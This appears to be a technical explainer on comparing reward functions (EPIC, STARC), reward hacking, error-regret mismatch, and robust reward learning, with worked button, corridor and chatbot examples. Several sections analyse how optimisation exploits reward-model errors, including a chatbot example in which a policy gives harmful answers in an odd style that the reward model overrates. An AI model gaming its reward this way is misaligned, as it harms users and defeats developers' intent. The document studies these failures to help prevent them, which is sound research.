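The obvious way to measure the difference between two reward functions is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance can be large when two reward functions lead to the same choices and small when they conflict. Multiplying every reward by 100 can greatly increase the distance from the original function without changing any choice. A function with very small rewards is close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

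Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of three buttons, A, B or C. The intended rewards are 0.02 for A, 0.01 for B and 0 for C. The table compares this reward function with three others. The last column gives the largest possible loss from switching to a policy that the other function rates at least as highly, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Other reward function | Rewards for A, B, C | L2 distance | STARC distance | Largest loss |
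|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled up | 2, 1, 0 | 2.21 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 0.02, 0, 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reversed | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.028 | 1 | 1 |

By L2 distance, the harmless function is by far the furthest from the intended one.

### The EPIC and STARC distances

Two better measures first remove the differences that do not matter and then compare what is left. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It starts by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

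C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the analyst chooses. Potential shaping cancels out of this expression, so all shaped versions of a reward function have the same standard version. The second step samples transitions from a "coverage distribution" and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when either reward function is multiplied by a positive constant.

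The button example has only one state, so the first step just subtracts the average reward, 0.01. The intended rewards become 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and the swapped ones become 0.01, −0.01 and 0. Their correlation is 0.5, which gives a distance of √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes S′-redistribution, the changes that keep the average reward of each action. One way to do this uses the expected return V(s) from each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random:

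c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The next steps divide each result by its size and measure the distance between the scaled results. The table uses L2 for both steps and halves the distance, so that 1 means opposite rankings. STARC and EPIC give the same values for the buttons because each button always leads to the same next state, which leaves nothing to redistribute.

In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues prove that these distances bound regret from both sides. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π by the two reward functions, and d the distance between them. If J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then

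J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two functions. A matching lower bound guarantees that some pair of policies loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, for another constant L. The distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC by at most constant factors.

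These bounds cover every pair of policies, including ones that nobody would choose. With B and C swapped, the best policy is still to press A, so an agent that optimises fully loses nothing. The loss of 0.75 comes from comparing "always C" with an even mixture of A and B. The two score equally under the swapped function, but under the intended rewards the mixture averages 0.015 and C gives nothing. The distance indicates a risk if the best option disappears. If button A breaks, the two functions rank B and C in opposite orders, and the distance rises from 0.5 to 1. Gleave and colleagues use the same kind of case to argue against judging a reward function only by the policy it produces.

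The two distances suit different views of when objectives are the same. EPIC does not depend on what actions do in a given environment, so it can detect differences that would matter only in another. In one grid that Gleave and colleagues studied, two reward functions called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy as long as the agent never slips, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. On slippery ground, the best policy under Cliff takes a lower-reward route to avoid falling. STARC is tied to one environment, which makes the lower bound possible. If actions had no effect on what happened next or on the reward, every policy would have the same return, so no difference between reward functions could cause regret.

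Because of its generality, EPIC can overstate how much two reward functions differ. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that S′-redistribution alone can produce two functions that rank all policies the same way in the given environment but have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. However, STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a function and its shaped version was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were still in the correct order.

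### Distances depend on coverage

Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the regret of optimal policies in terms of EPIC:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards. K is large if an optimal policy often takes steps that the coverage distribution rarely samples. The bound can be too loose to help. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a typical size of 0.5, γ is 0.9, K is 10 and the distance is only 0.01, the bound on regret is 8, while the maximum possible regret is 10.

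Poor coverage also causes problems in practice. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage for a maze in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They compared it with two learned reward functions, one trained on reward labels and the other on comparisons.

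| Reward function | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, expert's route | EPIC distance, mixture of both | True return after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Mirage looks like the best of the three when they are compared on random movement or on the expert's route, because neither often reaches the remote spot. The mixture does reach it, which reveals the difference. The two learned functions also worked when the wall was moved to a place where routes from the first maze run straight into it.

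### Proxies that reverse no choice

Almost any imperfect proxy can mislead, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same return, as Skalse and colleagues restate the result in the STARC paper.

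The button example shows why random choice matters. Suppose the intended rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If the agent must always press the same button, the proxy never reverses the intended order, though it fails to separate B from C. But if the agent can choose at random, it can switch from always pressing B to pressing A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. This raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the average intended reward from 1 to 0.8.

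The theorem does not apply if the agent has only a limited set of policies, such as the three constant ones here. It also doesn't give the size of the loss or the chance that training would cause it. An agent that fully optimises this proxy presses A every time, which is also best by the intended rewards. Almost every proxy is hackable, so developers learn little from finding out that theirs is. They learn more from measuring how much the proxy differs from the intended rewards, using a metric such as STARC.

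### Low error in training, high regret afterwards

Mirage was built to deceive, but *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) examines when an ordinary learned reward function could fail in the same way. The paper calls this failure error-regret mismatch, in which the learned function is accurate on the training data but the policy that maximises it has high regret.

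They call a data distribution D safe if every learned reward function with average error at most ε on D leads only to policies with regret below a limit L. They measure error relative to the range of the true rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 (best policy) to 1 (worst).

Their first result is encouraging. If D gives every action in every state some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. The trouble is how small ε must be. The guarantee requires

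ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of J/range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L,

and the limit cannot be loosened by more than a factor of √2. With a huge number of possible actions, some must be extremely rare, and the permitted error shrinks with the rarest.

Suppose a chatbot receives a dangerous request. A refusal has a true reward of 1 and a harmful answer has a true reward of 0. In the training data, 60% of answers are refusals, 39.99% are ordinary harmful answers and 0.01% are harmful answers in a strange style, with a cat emoji in place of every space. The learned reward function scores the first two correctly but gives 2 to the strange style. Its average error is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer in the strange style, so its regret is 1.

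To rule this out, the average error would have to be below 0.0001, because raising the strange answer's score by 1 is the mistake that makes it look as good as a refusal with the least average error. More generally, D is safe in this example exactly when each of the three answers makes up more than ε of the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that a list of such conditions exists for every environment when training has no penalty, but writing it down requires knowing the true reward function.

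Collecting different data may not help either. If there are 1,000 harmful styles, at least one must make up 0.1% of the data or less, however the developers collect it. Fluri and colleagues show that if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no actions, every data distribution is unsafe.

### What a penalty for leaving the original policy changes

We can calculate how a penalty for departing from the starting version affects the chatbot, using the formula given earlier for the best policy under that penalty. The starting version gives the three answers as often as they appear in the data, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.5.

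| Learned score for the strange style | Average error | Regret without the penalty | Regret with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 |

With the penalty, the chatbot does slightly worse when the learned function is right, because it keeps giving some ordinary harmful answers. But the penalty makes a moderate mistake almost harmless, because a score of 2 does not outweigh the rarity of the strange style. This protection fails as the mistake grows, and an average error of 0.001 is enough to defeat it. In the last row, training has made the chatbot much worse than the starting version, which had a regret of 0.4.

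Fluri and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the error is small enough, the penalised policy is guaranteed to be better than the starting policy. But for any fixed error, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models put nearly all their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

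These worst-case results show that a harmful learned function is compatible with the data, not that training is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case. Optimisation makes the worst case more relevant, because it searches for overrated answers. Suppose there are 10,000 strange styles, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a score far too high. The chance that at least one does is over 99.99%, and finding one is enough for a policy to get an inflated score.

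### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning can also err because it relies on assumptions about how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when those assumptions are wrong. In their setup, the true reward function produces the person's behaviour by one rule, g, while the learner looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour by another rule, f. The rule f is robust to this mismatch if every reward function the learner could settle on is within a small STARC distance of the true one.

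| What the learner gets wrong | Does a small mistake guarantee a small error? |
|---|---|
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person errs (β), or the weight on the bonus for unpredictability | Yes, and so does a large one. The ranking of policies stays correct |
| The discount rate | No, however small the mistake |
| The transition probabilities | No, however small the mistake |
| The frequencies of the person's actions | No, for any rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward |

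For the discount rate and the transition probabilities, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. A reward function that rates everything equally is at a distance of 0.5 from any that doesn't, so the learner's guarantee is no better than if it had learned nothing.

A slightly wrong discount rate can produce a learned reward function that favours the wrong choice. Suppose a person can go straight to a goal for a reward of 0.5, or take a two-step detour with rewards of 0 and then 1. The person's discount rate is 0.9, so the detour is worth 0.9 and is the better choice. If the learner is set to 0.89 instead, rewards of 89 and −98.99 for the two steps also fit the person's behaviour, because 89 − 0.89 × 98.99 is about 0.9. At the person's real discount rate, however, these rewards make the detour worth 89 − 0.9 × 98.99, or about −0.09. This is less than 0.5, so the learned function makes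 the direct route the better choice.

If the learner also plans with a discount rate of 0.89, it takes the detour and copies the person correctly. The mistake matters when someone treats the learned reward function as a description of what the person wants, which is the use that concerns Skalse and Abate. The example also needs very large rewards that nearly cancel. If the learner were limited to rewards no larger than 2, changing the discount rate by 0.01 could change the detour's value by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions for this reason, but the restriction must not exclude the true one.

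Errors in the transition probabilities cause harm through S′-redistribution, as in the transfer theorem. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for particular next states while keeping the expected reward for each action in each state the same, but only under the original transition probabilities. For example, two reward functions that give the same average reward for each action on slippery ground can favour opposite actions on firm ground.

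Inferring preferences from action frequencies is unreliable when people are nearly indifferent. A person with β = 1 chooses option A 50.5% of the time if they prefer it to option B by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if they prefer B by the same amount. A small error in the count can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out small rewards does not solve this, because large rewards can cancel, as with potential shaping, and leave the person nearly indifferent.

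Experimental results are less discouraging than the theorems. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. Progress is therefore still possible, even though the theorems rule out a guarantee. Caution is most warranted when nobody can check the inferred reward against anything else.

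### Choosing for the worst case

Suppose the agent in the corridor finds the coin in cell 1, and the coin reward and the right-cell reward both still fit everything it has learned. It can walk left, walk right, choose at random, or use one step to ask its designer. Asking delays the reward until the third step, so the return is 0.81 instead of 0.9.

| Action | Regret if the coin is the objective | Regret if the right-hand cell is | Worst case |
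|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Go right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Choose at random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ask, then go | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Asking which objective is intended is best if the answer is reliable. If the agent can't ask, choosing between the two at random halves its worst-case expected loss, but the result is still unsatisfactory.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this comparison into a general procedure. The reward functions consistent with all the feedback form the "feasible set". The designer expresses the reward's intended use as a loss, such as a policy's regret or an estimate's error. For each available option, the procedure finds the largest loss that any function in the feasible set could cause, then picks the option where that loss is smallest. The designer can use this worst-case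 loss to judge whether the feedback is good enough for the purpose. The test based on invariance partitions gives only a yes or a no, so trivial and disastrous ambiguities can both fail it.

The Rob-ReL algorithm is designed for one kind of use, estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. In a small demonstration, a simulated person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and her true preference for one policy over another is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that fit her feedback still allowed any preference from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The usual practice of picking any reward function that fits could be wrong by as much as 1.64. These are worst-case limits for a single invented case, and an arbitrary pick might have come closer than the midpoint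 did.

The guarantee also requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set. Suppose Alice makes one mistaken comparison, and it wrongly narrows the range to between −0.62 and 0.20. The midpoint becomes −0.21, with a supposed maximum error of 0.41, but the actual error is 0.60. The estimate has become worse even though its error bound has shrunk. Widening the set to allow for mistakes avoids this, but if the set is too wide, every option has a very bad worst case and the procedure gives little guidance.

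### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, and models the probability of writing a given function as proportional to exp(β × the return, under the intended function, of the policy it produces there). The agent then uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each possible intended function, and plans cautiously across them.

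In the corridor, suppose the designer considered reward functions for the coin, the right-hand cell and the left-hand cell, and wrote the one for the right-hand cell. With β = 5 and equal initial probabilities, the coin and the right-hand cell each have a probability of about 49.5% of being what the designer wanted, and the left-hand cell has about 1%. When the coin moves, an agent that took the written reward literally would still walk right, but an agent using these probabilities has reason to hesitate, because a designer who wanted the coin could easily have written the same function.

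Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps containing lava, which was absent from the designer's training maps. Robots that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while robots that planned cautiously across the designer's possible intentions mostly avoided it.

The method cannot assign probability to an intention that nobody has listed. If the agent's list contains only the two end cells, the same calculation gives the right-hand cell a probability of about 99%, and the agent mistakenly walks away from the coin.

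### Ensembles

Developers who can't list the candidate objectives can train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They can score each output by the lowest score any model gives it, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This is a rough form of worst-case choice, with the trained models in place of the feasible set.

The benefit depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating the chatbot's strange style. If their errors are independent, the lowest score is too high only once in 100,000 cases. If they all learned the error from the same data, the lowest score is too high in 10% of cases. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with preference models fell between these extremes. Ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it.

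Shared mistakes also weaken a suggestion by Gleave and colleagues. When the true reward is unknown, they propose measuring the distances between models trained with different methods or data and placing more trust in larger clusters. This is reasonable if the models have little in common. But if all of them were trained on corridors with the coin on the right, the largest cluster may consist of models that reward reaching the right-hand cell. If every model makes this mistake, the distances between them won't reveal it.

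### Asking the question that separates the candidates

More comparisons from the training levels would not resolve that doubt, because both candidates predict the same answers there, but one well-chosen comparison might. To choose it, one predicts the answer to each possible question under each candidate and asks the question on which the predictions differ most. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, when the coin is in cell 1, a person who wants the coin picks "left" 71% of the time, and a person who wants the right-hand cell picks it 29% of the time. A single answer of "left" raises the probability of the coin reward from 50% to 71%, and five in a row raise it to 99%.

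Amin and Singh's method for choosing environments showed how large the savings can be, but it assumes the expert never makes mistakes. If the corridor's designer gives the wrong answer 29% of the time, the worst-case regret of asking once rises from 0.09 to 0.32. Asking three times and following the majority raises it further, to 0.38, because the extra delay adds more regret than the extra accuracy removes. Asking once is better than choosing at random as long as the designer is wrong less than 44% of the time.

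A question can also mislead the agent if it offers only the objectives the agent is already considering. Suppose the designer wants the coin, but cell 1 has a trapdoor, and the penalty of 10 for entering it outweighs the reward of 1 for the coin there. The training demonstrations fit this objective too, since the agent always walked right. If the agent asks "Do you want the coin or the right-hand cell?", the designer may truthfully reply "the coin". The agent then walks left into the trapdoor, for a return of 0.81 × (1 − 10), or −7.29. Avoiding cell 1 would have given a return of 0.

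If the agent asks "Should I go left or right?", the designer can take the trapdoor into account and reply "right", even though the agent has never considered the trapdoor. Asking about a specific action lets people use reasons missing from the agent's list of candidate objectives. This works only if they can foresee what the action will do, and a system that asks about every action loses much of its usefulness. Developers can reserve such questions for cases where the candidate objectives disagree and the possible regret is large. They can also allow the answer "neither", which would show that the list is incomplete.
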